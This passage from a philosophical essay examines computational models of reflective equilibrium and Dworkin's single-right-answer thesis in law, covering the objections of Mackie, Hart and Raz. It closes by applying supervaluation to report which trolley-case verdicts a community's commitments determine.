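Whether the commitments favour s4 can also depend on decisions the observer makes before calculating anything, such as when to ask the members for their reasons. Suppose the observer asks before the scoring begins, so that s4 is one of the members' starting commitments. Each system then gives up one starting commitment, either s2 or s4, so the two are equally faithful. The system built on s4 now beats its rival at every weighting that gives systematicity any weight.

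Adding cases that nobody has thought about can also change the result. Suppose the observer adds two sentences on which the members have no view, one about the flood and one about Loop, the case in which the side track curves back towards the five. Since s4 forbids both diversions, its system now answers six questions, but it still reverses only one starting commitment. One reversal in six lowers the score less than one in four, so at weights (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) this system scores 0.990. Its rival still scores 0.988, so the order flips back even though the members' opinions have not changed.

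Because of how systematicity is measured, the total score in the small pool can also be higher when the members give up two of their three firm judgments, though few people would call that the best way to organize them. Suppose the members keep only s1, use it as their single principle and stop having any view about the bystander or the man on the bridge. Account and systematicity are then both 1, and faithfulness is 0.75. At weights (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) the total is 0.975, compared with 0.913 for keeping all three judgments.

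The model counts principles regardless of their wording, so one long, complicated principle counts the same as one short one. If the pool contained the sentence "s1, s2 and s3 are all true", a theory consisting of only that sentence would score a perfect 1. A principle about "zusing" people could score equally well. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles and artificial predicates like "grue" out of the pool. This works, but the observer then has to decide without help from the score which principles are too complicated or artificial.

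The four-sentence pool also leaves out the principles that fit all three judgments. Suppose the observer adds the use principle, the redirection principle and the accepted-risk principle, along with the background beliefs each needs to yield the judgments. A theory whose only principle is one of these three has a systematicity of 1. The members can accept all of its content without giving up anything they started with, so account and faithfulness are also 1. Each of the three systems therefore scores 1 at every weighting and beats the system built on s4, but two of them permit opening the floodgate and the third forbids it.

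### Searching one step at a time

Even a computer can compare every combination of theory and commitments only when the pool is small. Beisbart and colleagues therefore also describe a search that adjusts the two in turn:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest score.
3. Repeat both steps until neither changes anything.

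If several choices tie for first place, the search keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. The score never falls, and the search always ends because there are only finitely many combinations.

The search doesn't always end at the best combination, and the trolley example shows why. At weights (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the system built on s4 would score 0.994 and its rival 0.950. But at the first step the members still accept s2, which s4 contradicts. With these commitments, s4 scores 0.926 as a theory, while the theory that lists the three judgments scores 0.946. The search selects the list, adds the denial of s4 to the commitments and stops at 0.950. To reach 0.994, it would have to change the theory and the commitments together, and no step allows that.

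Two observers with the same pool, commitments and weights could therefore report different systems if one ran the search and the other compared every combination. Which is right depends on whether "the best system" means the one people would reach by adjusting their views properly or the one with the highest score. Beisbart and colleagues raise a similar question about justification. They lean towards judging the steps by the states they lead to, but leave other answers open.

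They tested the search on 500 random sets of starting commitments, using a pool of seven sentences and weights (0.35, 0.55, 0.10). It ended at a global optimum 95% of the time, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. They then ran it another 500 times on their four worked examples with random weights, and the figures fell to 88% and 65%.

In one of those examples, chance settles the outcome. The community starts with five judgments, a, b, c, d and e. One principle implies a, b and c but contradicts d. Another implies c, d and e but contradicts b. The two principles are symmetrical, so neither has an advantage. Each leads to a full equilibrium that scores 0.992, reversing one starting judgment and dropping another. A random choice at the first step of the search determines which equilibrium it reaches.

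### Thousands of random moralities

Freivogel used the model to find out how often different results occur. He generated 13,000 random structures, each with seven sentences and between five and eight arguments. The sentences were only letters, with no moral content. For each structure he drew two random sets of starting commitments, which gave 26,000 cases. He chose the weights (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) because searches at these weights often ended in a full equilibrium.

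A little over half of the cases, 13,621, reached at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 reached only one. In the remaining 23% of these, ties during the search led to different full equilibria, although the starting commitments, arguments and weights were the same.

Agreement was much rarer between different starting points. In 2,444 pairs, each set of starting commitments led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were the same in 648 of those pairs, or 27%.

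Freivogel also used a less demanding test, which counts two sets of commitments as compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction, even if one covers questions that the other leaves open. Among pairs in which both sides reached a full equilibrium, the share that were compatible rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with everything, whereas a full equilibrium never contradicts itself. Part of the rise therefore comes from removing contradictions within individual sets, rather than from the sets moving closer to each other.

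Some critics have suspected that reflective equilibrium could justify almost anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 structures and tried every possible start. Someone can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starts if we leave out the empty one. In a typical structure only 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, and these ended in just 22 different sets of commitments. (Both figures are medians.)

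So the method discards most combinations of views. But in all 30 structures, every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. Someone who wants to defend a particular claim can therefore find a starting point from which the method leads to it. When the starting point was fixed, the results together included every sentence and every negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases. This matters to an observer, who has to start from the community's list.

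Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | One start leads to one result | Two starts lead to the same result | Compatible pairs, before and after | Different results per structure (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
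| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

Changing the weights greatly affected how often two starting points led to the same result, but hardly affected how often a single starting point led to only one result. Giving systematicity more weight reduced the number of different results, and Freivogel thinks critics have overlooked how strongly it pushes people towards agreement. He is probably right, but observers should be careful with this kind of agreement. If a community's members don't care much about tidy principles, a heavy weight on systematicity would make observers agree by adding a preference the community does not have.

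The table also shows that results can be robust on average but fragile in a particular case. In the four-sentence trolley example, the system built on s4 scores higher than the one that keeps the three judgments at four of the five weightings. At the last one, it scores lower, 0.9725 to 0.9750.

### Ten people who consider one case at a time

Beisbart and colleagues' model evaluates every available theory at each step of the search, so the search can vary only when there are ties. People usually think about one case at a time and adjust their views as they go. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated this process with communities of ten agents who did not talk to each other.

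A case in their model is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a paradigm case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which a case may differ from the paradigm. Suppose two members of the example community share a paradigm of cheating in which the seller lies, the seller profits, the buyer is harmed, and the buyer is a neighbour. They think a sale is cheating if it matches at least three of these four features. They then hear about a seller who profited by keeping quiet about a defect that harmed the buyer, a stranger. They both feel that this was cheating, but it differs from the paradigm in two features, because the seller didn't lie and the buyer wasn't a neighbour.

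Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents can deal with such a conflict by changing the paradigm, changing the tolerance, suppressing the intuition or postponing the case. Two people who both change the paradigm as little as possible may still reach different principles. One makes the paradigm a silent seller and a neighbour, while the other makes it a lying seller and a stranger. Both new principles cover the troublesome case. Now suppose a seller profits by keeping quiet with a neighbour, who comes to no harm. This is cheating under the first principle, because only the harm is missing, but not under the second, because three features differ.

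In the simulations, each case had five features, so there were 32 cases and 128 possible principles, leaving aside those that cover everything or nothing. An agent's decision to accept or reject a case was final, and later changes to the principle had to respect it. These rules guaranteed that every agent would eventually reach an equilibrium.

The agents rarely reached the same one. When they had little in common, ten agents ended up with close to ten different equilibria on average. To bring the number down reliably, they had to share all of the following:

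- the principle they started with;
- their tendencies in dealing with conflicts;
- a ranking of which features matter most;
- the proportion of cases about which they had intuitions;
- the order in which they considered the cases.

Even then, agents who chose among the four responses at random did worse than those who mostly kept to one. Agents who mainly adjusted their tolerance converged best, partly because they had only four levels to choose from. But some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases.

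More intuitions led to more divergence. This is surprising, because more judgments should leave fewer principles that fit them. The divergence grew because each intuition can conflict with an agent's current principle and so force a choice. Early choices restrict later ones, so small differences build up. Agents could diverge even when they had the same intuitions and began with the same principle.

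Most of the simulations assigned intuitions to cases at random, which is unlike any real morality. Baumgaertner and Lassiter therefore also tried a pattern in which agents had an intuition to accept a case only if it had a particular feature. This helped when agents had intuitions about at most a tenth of the cases, but made no visible difference above that.

This last result may be largely due to the kind of principle the agents could use. Any principle that covers its paradigm also covers every case that differs from it in any one feature, so no principle can include a condition such as "only if the seller lies". The agents were therefore bound to run into conflicts with even orderly intuitions. People who could state the condition in words might do much better.

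Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour the method, so we should not expect real people to converge more easily. This is plausible for the guarantee that every agent reaches an equilibrium, but less so for the rule that decisions about cases are final, because people who can reopen cases can sometimes undo the effects of the order in which they considered them. The agents also never discuss anything, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that discussion would make them converge much faster.

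They mention courts as an example of how people coordinate in practice. Judges who have to follow earlier decisions are less free to disagree with each other. But the law they arrive at may still depend on which case came first, as with the weaver's debt.

### What seven sentences can show

A single example from these models is enough to prove that the rules of reflective equilibrium do not guarantee one result, even when stated exactly and followed perfectly. The models also show how particular features of the method work, such as how a preference for systematic theories reduces the number of results.

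These results are poor evidence about how often a real morality would have a unique best system. The 77% figure comes from random structures of seven meaningless sentences, and it excludes the nearly half of cases that never reached a full equilibrium. Freivogel doubts that realistic examples would do better. A detailed application can easily involve more than a hundred sentences, which allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ different sets of commitments and many more opportunities for ties. But members of a real community learn their morality from each other, so their starting points are probably much more alike than two random sets, and their judgments probably follow some pattern.

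The models also omit things that often settle real disagreements. In Beisbart and colleagues' version, every commitment counts equally, so a firm judgment is as easy to give up as a hesitant one. They note that a measure of strength would be simple to add. But someone would still have to say how strong each commitment is, and the difficulties of combining many people's confidence would return.

Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, acknowledges that the model treats sentences as units and cannot represent their parts, or words such as "must" and "may". A computer therefore cannot work out that a principle about killing applies to the judge. The observer has to supply that link, and two observers who understand "killing" differently may supply different ones. The model also handles only deductive arguments, so it cannot represent one claim making another merely more probable.

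The simulations also don't distinguish verdicts about cases from principles, because their sentences have no content. Two results that differ only in a principle count as different, even if the engineer would get the same answer from both. The share of starting points with more than one result may therefore overstate how often the verdicts conflict.

### Whether disagreement discredits the method

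Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath set out an influential objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They granted, for the sake of argument, that each person who follows reflective equilibrium will reach a single result, but people with different starting points may reach different results without anyone making a mistake. One might expect a good method of inquiry to move rational people toward agreement over time. If reflective equilibrium does not, it seems too weak to justify anyone's moral views.

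The simulations support the factual part of this objection. Different starting points usually led to different results in Freivogel's model, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that people could diverge even from the same starting point. The second result also casts doubt on one possible remedy, letting people begin only with judgments they are justified in holding, because people with the same justified judgments might still respond differently to the first conflict.

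Pluralists such as Freivogel, Catherine Elgin and Tanja Rechnitzer reply, as Scanlon did, that a method can justify more than one view. Freivogel argues that demanding a unique result is too strict, and that the simulations show that the method narrows the options a good deal and makes views somewhat more alike. Michael DePaul similarly expected wide reflective equilibrium to leave a small number of significantly different moral views. Freivogel suggests always reporting an equilibrium together with the starting commitments, arguments and weights that produced it. Pluralists can add that reflection can continue after people reach an equilibrium, because learning that others have reached a different one gives them a new reason to reconsider their own, and neither model includes this.

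The reply is reasonable if justification depends on what a person has to go on, since two detectives with different evidence may justifiably suspect different people. It will not satisfy those who think moral truth requires rational people to converge. They may also wonder how a method can justify a claim when it would have justified the opposite claim from another starting point.

Someone describing a community can set much of this dispute aside. Communities with different commitments should get different descriptions, so a method isn't flawed for preserving those differences. Different starting points are a problem only when two observers list different commitments for the same community, perhaps because one counted the herders and the other did not.

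Kelly and McGrath set aside the harder problem for an observer, in which one list leads to several results. Reporting the starting commitments, arguments and weights does not solve it, because there can still be a tie when all of these are the same. In the trolley example, the use, redirection and accepted-risk principles all score perfectly, so changing the weights cannot separate them.

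## Breaking ties by moral merit: the dispute over single right answers in law

Anyone who wants a single verdict on the flood still needs a way to choose among the use, redirection and accepted-risk principles. Judges face a similar problem when statutes and past decisions could support either side of a case. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even then there is almost always one right answer. If two accounts fit the law equally well, he thought, one will nearly always be morally better, and judges should follow that one. *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin 1978), a revised version of a 1977 essay, sets out the argument.

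### The Sunday contract

Suppose a legislature enacts that "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The public disagrees about whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious. Few legislators considered the question when they voted, and the legislators are now evenly split on it. Many people would say there is no right answer about whether Tom's contract is valid.

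They might mean that there is a third category between valid and invalid, just as middle age lies between youth and old age. A legislature could create one by declaring contracts "inchoate" if the younger party is between sixteen and twenty, and leaving judges free to enforce them or not. But lawyers have no such word, and they treat "not valid" as the denial of "valid".

Alternatively, they might mean that there is no third category but that neither answer is true. Dworkin considers three arguments for this.

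- *Vagueness.* The word "sacrilegious" has no sharp boundary. But the effect of a statute also depends on how judges interpret statutes. If they held that a vague statute changes the law only in clear cases, Tom's contract would be valid.
- *Positivism.* Legal positivists hold that law exists only because of something people have done, such as issuing a command or accepting a custom. If nobody has ever decided about Sunday contracts, perhaps neither answer is true. Dworkin replies that if a contract is valid exactly when some authority has made it so, then it is not valid when no authority has.
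- *Controversy.* Reasonable lawyers might go on disagreeing after they had learned every physical fact and every fact about what people do and think. If so, perhaps nothing is left that could make one side right.

The argument from controversy matters most for a community's morality, because an observer could know every member's view of every case they have considered and still not know what to say about the flood. Dworkin answers the argument with an example from literature.

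### David Copperfield's secrets

Some Dickens scholars agree to discuss David Copperfield as though he were a real person, and they need a rule for what they may assert. Dworkin describes three:

- *Strict rule.* They may assert only what Dickens wrote and what follows from it.
- *Probability rule.* They may also assert whatever would very likely be true of a real person with David's known characteristics.
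- *Explanation rule.* They may also assert a claim if it explains what David did, said and thought better than its denial does.

Suppose someone asks whether David had an affair with his school friend Steerforth. Dickens did not say so, and nothing he wrote rules it out. Under the strict rule, the scholars can neither assert nor deny it. Under the explanation rule, they can argue that an affair makes better sense of David's later behaviour, or that it does not. Dworkin says the game assumes there are "facts of narrative consistency". No scientific method could demonstrate them, because nobody lived the life Dickens described.

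The strict rule resembles the strict sense in which commitments imply a verdict, and the explanation rule resembles the looser sense, in which the best system for the commitments yields the verdict. Dworkin thinks lawyers in the United States and Britain follow something like the explanation rule. He also says that which rule a country's lawyers follow is a question of fact.

Dworkin imagines a philosopher who visits the scholars and tells them that facts of narrative consistency do not exist. He replies that if the visitor stayed and took part, the visitor would probably form opinions about David and give reasons for them. The visitor could hardly keep these opinions while insisting that nobody has any reason to prefer one view to another. Even a machine that predicted each scholar's opinions from their blood chemistry would not show that the game was based on an illusion. The scholars would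 still have the reasons their training taught them to recognise, and they never supposed that narrative consistency was a physical property like the weight of iron.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only demonstrable claims can be better or worse supported. An error theorist can accept it too, because saying that an affair explains David's conduct does not assume that anything binds people regardless of what they want. But the example does not show that one side is always right. If nothing in the novel makes it more or less likely that David had type A blood, Dworkin agrees that the scholars should neither assert nor deny it. He therefore needs a further argument that such questions are rare in law.

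### Fit, then political morality

On Dworkin's account, a claim about the law is true if the best justification of the settled law makes a better case for it than for the contrary claim. He uses two tests to decide which theory provides the best justification. The first, *fit*, is roughly how much of the settled law someone who held the theory would enact. The second, *political morality*, is how close the theory comes to capturing the rights people really have. If two theories fit equally well, the morally better one provides the better justification.

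Dworkin accepts that ties in fit may occur in a young legal system with few settled rules. In a modern and complex system, he thinks, they will be so rare as to be "exotic". Political morality makes an overall tie even less likely. A utilitarian judge, for example, would find it incredible that two theories that lead to different decisions in a case would produce exactly the same amount of happiness. If political morality rests instead on a right to equal concern and respect, Dworkin finds it hard to see how two conceptions of respect could be exactly equally good. He allows that they might be impossible to compare, but he does not think anyone has shown this.

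He also warns critics that they are unlikely to refute him by searching the law reports. Judges argue in every opinion that one side has the better case, and dissenting judges argue the same for the other side, so lawyers will dispute any example of a tie. He is right about this, but the lack of undisputed examples doesn't support his view either. Judges have to decide for somebody and give reasons, so the reports would look much the same if ties were common.

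Dworkin combined the two tests in different ways. Kress (1999), in *Coherentist Methodology is Morally Better Than Either its Proponents Or its Critics Think*, points out that Dworkin sometimes described a minimum level of fit that every theory must reach, but in *Law's Empire* (1986) looked for the best combination of fit and moral appeal. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge who believes in moral facts has three theories and can give each a moral score out of 100.

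| Theory | Settled law it reproduces | Moral score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60 |
| B | 90% | 80 |
| C | 82% | 95 |

If moral merit only breaks ties in fit, A wins. If moral merit decides among all theories that fit at least 85% of the law, B wins. If the judge adds the scores for fit and moral merit, C wins. So even someone who knew all the moral facts would need to know how to combine merit with fit to name the right answer.

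### What is left for a moral sceptic

Dworkin admits that a moral sceptic will see no use for political morality. If no theory is morally better than another, a case that fit cannot settle has no right answer. An error theorist is in this position and so has to ask whether fit alone can produce a unique result.

A simple calculation supports Dworkin about exact ties, because it shows that they become less likely as the number of settled rules grows. Suppose two theories each have a 90% chance of reproducing any given rule, independently of each other. The chance that they reproduce exactly the same number of rules is about 19% with 25 settled rules and about 2% with 2,500.

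But a narrow victory depends on how the judge counts. One theory might fail to reproduce four minor parking rules, while another fails to reproduce one basic rule about murder. The second fits better if every rule counts equally, but the first fits better if the murder rule counts as much as five parking rules. The number of rules may also depend on whether the legislature put them in one section of a statute or ten. Dworkin's definition of fit includes no method for weighing rules. A tie is unlikely under any single method of counting, but different reasonable methods can produce different winners.

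The calculation also assumes that each theory gets some rules wrong. The use and redirection principles get none wrong, so they will stay tied until the community judges a case on which they differ. If one new case in a thousand is like that, the chance that none appears is still about 37% after a thousand new cases, but less than 1% after five thousand. Most ties between natural principles should therefore break eventually as the community judges more cases.

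This helps less with the questions people want answered. Few people go to court over a question that past decisions clearly settle, and nobody asks an ethics committee whether murder is wrong. Courts and ethics committees disproportionately get cases where past judgments are few or conflict. Right answers could therefore exist for nearly all possible cases but for a much smaller share of the disputed ones.

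### Whether a denser record helps

In the simulations of people who consider one case at a time, more judgments led to more divergence. This result is compatible with Dworkin's view, because he imagines someone who compares finished theories with the whole of the settled law, while the simulated agents built their theories case by case and could not reopen old cases. A dense record could have a single best theory that most people working case by case would never find.

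The model that scores whole systems is closer to what Dworkin had in mind, and it produced ties from a single starting list. However, its random structures had only seven sentences, so Dworkin could reply that they resemble the young legal systems in which he expects ties. Neither model tests his claim about large and organised bodies of law.

Real judges are somewhat like the simulated agents, because each of their decisions becomes part of the settled law. Kress has argued that this makes legal reasoning which aims at coherence path dependent. As with the weaver's debt, the settled rules can depend on which question came up first. There could still be a right answer on each date, but the right answer in December would depend on which dispute arose in March.

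Evidence from law itself is mixed. *The Antinomy of Coherence and Determinacy* (Edmundson, 1996) discusses a 1916 case in which a car owner sued the manufacturer, Buick, after a wheel collapsed and injured him. He had bought the car from a dealer, and the older rule let people sue only those with whom they had a contract. But a New York court had already made an exception for a mislabelled poison. That exception could be read narrowly, as covering only things that are destructive in normal use, such as explosives, or broadly, as covering anything likely to endanger life if badly made. The broad reading also accounted for decisions about scaffolds, coffee urns and bottles of aerated water, so these further cases gave Judge Benjamin Cardozo a reason to prefer it. However, cases about a boiler and a mechanical saw gave the narrow reading some support.

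In other disputes, extra cases supply more arguments for both sides. Edmundson recounts an example by the legal scholar Mark Tushnet in which a "People's Power Collective" seizes a private electricity company's plant and the company asks a court to remove the collective. Almost any judge would do so, but Tushnet builds an argument for the collective from two US Supreme Court decisions. One barred judges from enforcing agreements not to sell houses to people of certain races. Read broadly, it implies that judges act for the state whenever they enforce private rights. The other required a state to give a poor defendant a free copy of the trial transcript needed for an appeal, which on a broad reading implies that the state may not enforce the market's unequal distribution of important goods. Together, these readings would forbid the court to help the company.

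Later courts prevented this by confining the two decisions to narrow kinds of case. Edmundson calls such boundaries partitions. He argues that they make law more determinate, because judges can ignore most of it when deciding a dispute, but also less coherent, because the partitions separate its parts. Anyone looking for the principles behind the entire law removes the partitions and has to deal with every conflict at once.

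A conflict between principles does not create a tie if a further principle settles it. When a nearly finished dam threatened the snail darter, a small fish, the Supreme Court had to choose between the plain words of a statute, which required work to stop, and the likely wishes of Congress, which had already spent over $64 million on the dam. The Court followed the words. A general rule that plain words come before likely wishes would make this the right answer, but lawyers also have reasons for the opposite rule. So a larger record makes ties rarer only if it contains enough guidance on how to rank its parts.

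### Mackie's objection

In *The Third Theory of Law*, Mackie placed Dworkin's theory between legal positivism and natural law. He saw it partly as a description of how judges reason and partly as a plea for them to reason more speculatively, and he objected that it would make law less certain and less determinate. In a passage Edmundson quotes, Mackie observed that a precedent never dictates exactly one general rule, and that judges gain "a much larger degree of freedom" if they also have to frame hypotheses about abstract principles of justice.

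Dworkin replied that a judge may not adopt a principle merely because it is attractive. The principle must first meet the minimum level of fit, which means accounting for enough of what legislatures and courts have done. Kress thinks this reply is at odds with *Law's Empire*, where a judge looks for the best overall combination of fit and moral appeal. Even if we accept the minimum, it addresses only the worry that judges will ignore the law. Several theories may meet it, as A and B do in the table, and the judge still has to choose among them.

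Dworkin can also reply that Mackie confuses having no answer with being hard to answer, since a legal question may have an answer even if lawyers never agree on it. If there are facts about which principles are morally best, most of the choices Mackie thinks are open would be mistakes. If there are no such facts, as Mackie believed, nothing makes one choice correct, and the law is less determinate than Dworkin claims. Their disagreement about law therefore depends largely on a disagreement about morality, and an error theorist has to side with Mackie.

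### Hart's objection

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that existing law sometimes provides no answer, and that judges must then make new law within limits. He defended this view against Dworkin in the posthumous 1994 *Postscript* to *The Concept of Law*.

Hart agreed that judges look for principles behind the settled rules rather than simply putting away their law books and legislating. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, for example, Lord Atkin identified a general duty to take care of one's neighbours behind many separate rules about carelessness. But Hart thought this only postpones the moment when a judge has to make law. In a hard case, different principles support competing analogies. The law would settle the choice only if it also contained a unique set of higher principles to rank the others, and Hart saw no reason to expect one in every case.

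Dworkin would look for the ranking in the theory that best justifies the law as a whole. He thought the law seems incomplete only because positivists leave out its implicit principles. Hart replied that no English or American court has explicitly used such a test. Dworkin conceded that no human judge could carry it out in full and invented a superhuman judge, Hercules, who could. He thought real judges imitate Hercules in a limited way.

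As evidence, Dworkin pointed out that judges and lawyers talk about finding the law even in the hardest cases. Hart called this ritual language, and noted that distinguished judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes, Cardozo and Lord Reid acknowledged that they sometimes had to make law. His reply seems reasonable, because judges have an obvious motive to present a controversial decision as something they discovered. Still, these judges could have been wrong about their own work, so neither their statements nor courtroom language proves whether judges sometimes make law.

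Dworkin also objected that lawmaking by unelected judges is undemocratic, and that it is unfair to apply a new rule to people who have already acted. Hart answered that legislatures can usually reverse what judges do, and that nobody can have relied on settled law where there was none. Even if Dworkin's objections succeed, they show only that it would be better if the law already contained an answer, not that it does.

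Hart preferred to leave open whether moral judgments are objective. Either way, he said, a judge who has to apply a moral test should make the best moral judgment they can, and it makes no practical difference whether we call the result finding law or making it. That may be true for a judge, who must decide the case today, but the difference matters for someone who reports what the law, or a community's morality, already implied, because the report is true only if there was something to find.

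### Raz's objection

Dworkin looks for principles behind the whole practice of law, including its history. Joseph Raz, another leading legal positivist, thought this was the wrong thing to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* explains that for Raz the main objects of legal interpretation are the decisions of authorities. A tax law passed by one government and a labour law passed by its opponents may have had different aims. Reading them as parts of a single plan attributes to the legislators a plan that none had.

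Raz (1992), in *The Relevance of Coherence*, suspected that coherence accounts of morality and law owed much of their popularity to Rawls's writings on reflective equilibrium, and that Dworkin encouraged the trend in law. Raz doubted that morality forms a tightly unified system, because people care about several things that do not derive from one source. Small areas of morality can still be orderly, as when the rules about promises follow from a few principles, even if those principles have nothing to do with the rules about courage.

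In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin answered that a government should act on a consistent set of principles towards all its citizens, an ideal he called integrity. Suppose a parliament divided over abortion forbids it to women born in even years and allows it to women born in odd years. Most people find this compromise objectionable, even though it may give each side a fair share of what it wants. Dworkin thought that integrity explains why, and that it gives judges a reason to read the law as if a single author had written it.

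*Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* distinguishes coherence as part of an account of what the law is from coherence as a value that law ought to live up to. Dworkin combines the two. The abortion example is good evidence that people value coherence, but it does not show that their laws are coherent or that exactly one set of principles underlies them.

This distinction matters even more for someone describing a community's morality. Perhaps the farmers' views on land come from an old religion and the fishers' views on the lake come from a treaty. The best single system for both might be one that nobody in the valley has relied on. If the members themselves try to treat all their moral views as one whole, then looking for such a system is consistent with something they accept. If they do not, a good description may have to treat their views on land and on the lake separately.

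### From law to a community's morality

Dworkin's test requires a body of settled law against which to measure fit. As Hart pointed out, lawyers identify that law from agreed sources, such as statutes and the decisions of higher courts. Two lawyers who disagree about the best justification are therefore usually justifying the same statutes. A community's morality has no official record, so an observer has to compile one, and the choices involved change what a system has to fit.

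Courts also change the questions they decide. Once the highest court rules on Tom's contract, the ruling joins the record, and later theories have to account for it. The valley's members can argue all winter about the weaver's daughter without any such result. They also don't have to reach a decision. A judge must rule for Tom or for Tim, but an observer of the valley can report that the community's commitments leave a question open.

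Dworkin's point about validity does not apply to a community's commitments either. He considers the argument that "the law provides that the contract is valid" and "the law provides that the contract is not valid" might both be false because the law might be silent. He replies that this treats the law as a person who can say one thing, the opposite or nothing. But a community consists of people, who can do that. The members may accept that opening the floodgate is permitted, accept that it is not, or have no view, and their commitments may support neither answer. So even if opening it must be either permitted or not permitted, "their commitments imply that it is permitted" and "their commitments imply that it is not" can both be false.

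People judge each other daily over promises, gossip and unpaid debts, so an observer could collect thousands of a community's judgments on these subjects, and one principle might well fit them better than any other. But the example community has only three judgments about runaway trolleys and diverted floods. In this area its morality is like Dworkin's young legal system, where he himself expects ties.

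Breaking those ties by moral merit also makes less sense when describing a community than when deciding a court case. According to Hart, Dworkin's theory presupposes that the point of law is to justify the use of force. If a judge is about to take someone's money or liberty, it is reasonable to ask for the morally best reading of the law. An observer describing a community isn't using force on anyone. Suppose a caste society's judgments fit two principles equally well, one based on contempt for the lower caste and the other on a sincere but mistaken belief that the castes need different kinds of work. The second principle may be less bad, but that is no evidence that the members hold it.

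In a related objection, Hart argued that if the settled law is wicked, the principles that best justify it may be merely the least wicked ones that fit, and these justify nothing. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, discusses the puzzle that unjust law creates for theories that tie law to morality, which positivists appear to escape because they deny any necessary connection between the two. Dworkin came to accept that some legal systems may be too evil for any acceptable interpretation, though we can still call them law in a looser sense. A description of a community's morality cannot set evil communities aside in this way, because they have moral commitments too.

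The required degree of fit may also differ. Kress notes that Rawls did not require ethical principles to fit people's considered judgments closely, but did require judges' interpretations to fit the constitution and precedents closely. The lower standard for ethics suits someone trying to improve their moral views. An observer needs something nearer to the legal standard, because a system that overrides many of the members' judgments, however attractive, is a poor account of what they accept.

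An error theorist could keep a version of Dworkin's tie-breaker by replacing real moral merit with moral merit as the community's members see it. Suppose the members of the example community regard consent as the most important thing in morality, and have regularly treated it that way in disputes about marriage, work and trade. This would be evidence for the accepted-risk principle, and so for the verdict that the engineer must not open the gate. As Hart remarked, "description may still be description, even when what is described is an evaluation," so the observer would not have to agree that consent matters.

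Whether this works depends on facts about the community, much as Dworkin said that the rules of legal argument depend on the lawyers of a particular country. If the members treat unsettled moral questions as the Dickens scholars treat David's secrets, looking for the answer that makes most sense of what they already accept, and largely agree about which explanations are better, their practice can settle more than their three judgments do. If half of them find the use principle more convincing and half prefer accepted risk, their practice settles nothing about the flood.

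## Reporting what is determinate when several systems remain

Many communities have no shared practice of this kind. An observer may then have several systems and no way to choose among them without taking a moral side. The observer can still report some statements about the community's commitments that are true whichever system one prefers.

Suppose the members of the example community accept their three judgments and also s4, the claim that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. They then have to give up either s4 or s2. Giving up s4 leaves three candidate systems, built on the use, redirection and accepted-risk principles. Giving up s2 leaves one, built on s4. Each of these four systems rests on a single principle and gives up one starting commitment, so all four get the same score in the model by Beisbart and colleagues, whatever the weights.

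A system counts as acceptable if, under at least one defensible weighting, no rival beats it. All four systems are acceptable. The table gives their verdicts, including those on two of Thomson's cases. In Loop, the side track curves back, so the trolley will stop only if it hits the one man. In Hospital, making a gas that will save five patients releases fumes that kill a sixth.

| | Use | Redirection | Accepted risk | s4 | Common to all four |
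|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: framing an innocent person | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| s2: diverting the trolley | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | not required |
| s3: pushing the man | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Flood | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | not required |
| Loop | forbidden | permitted | permitted | forbidden | not required |
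| Hospital | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | not required |

### What all acceptable systems share

A cautious observer counts something as implied only if every acceptable system yields it. The commitments then imply that the judge may not frame an innocent person and that the bystander may not push the man off the bridge. They leave open whether the bystander may divert the trolley, although every member was confident that he may.

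The observer should report both that everyone believes the bystander may divert the trolley and that the members' commitments as a whole do not imply it, because they are also committed to s4, which rules the diversion out. If the members are surer of s2 than of s4, and settle such conflicts by confidence, only the systems that keep s2 are acceptable, and the permission to divert is again among the shared verdicts.

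Philosophers developed this way of reporting, called supervaluation, for vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that we could sharpen "tall" by drawing a line at any of many heights. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and false if it is false on every one. For a man of 1.8 metres, "he is tall" is neither true nor false. But "he is tall or he is not tall" is true, because every sharpening puts him on one side of the line.

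If we treat the four systems as sharpenings, the commitments imply "s2 or not s2" but imply neither half. Critics of supervaluation object to this pattern in the case of truth, asking how "P or Q" can be true when neither P nor Q is. The pattern is less puzzling when it concerns what commitments imply. A detective's evidence may imply that the butler or the gardener did it without implying which one.

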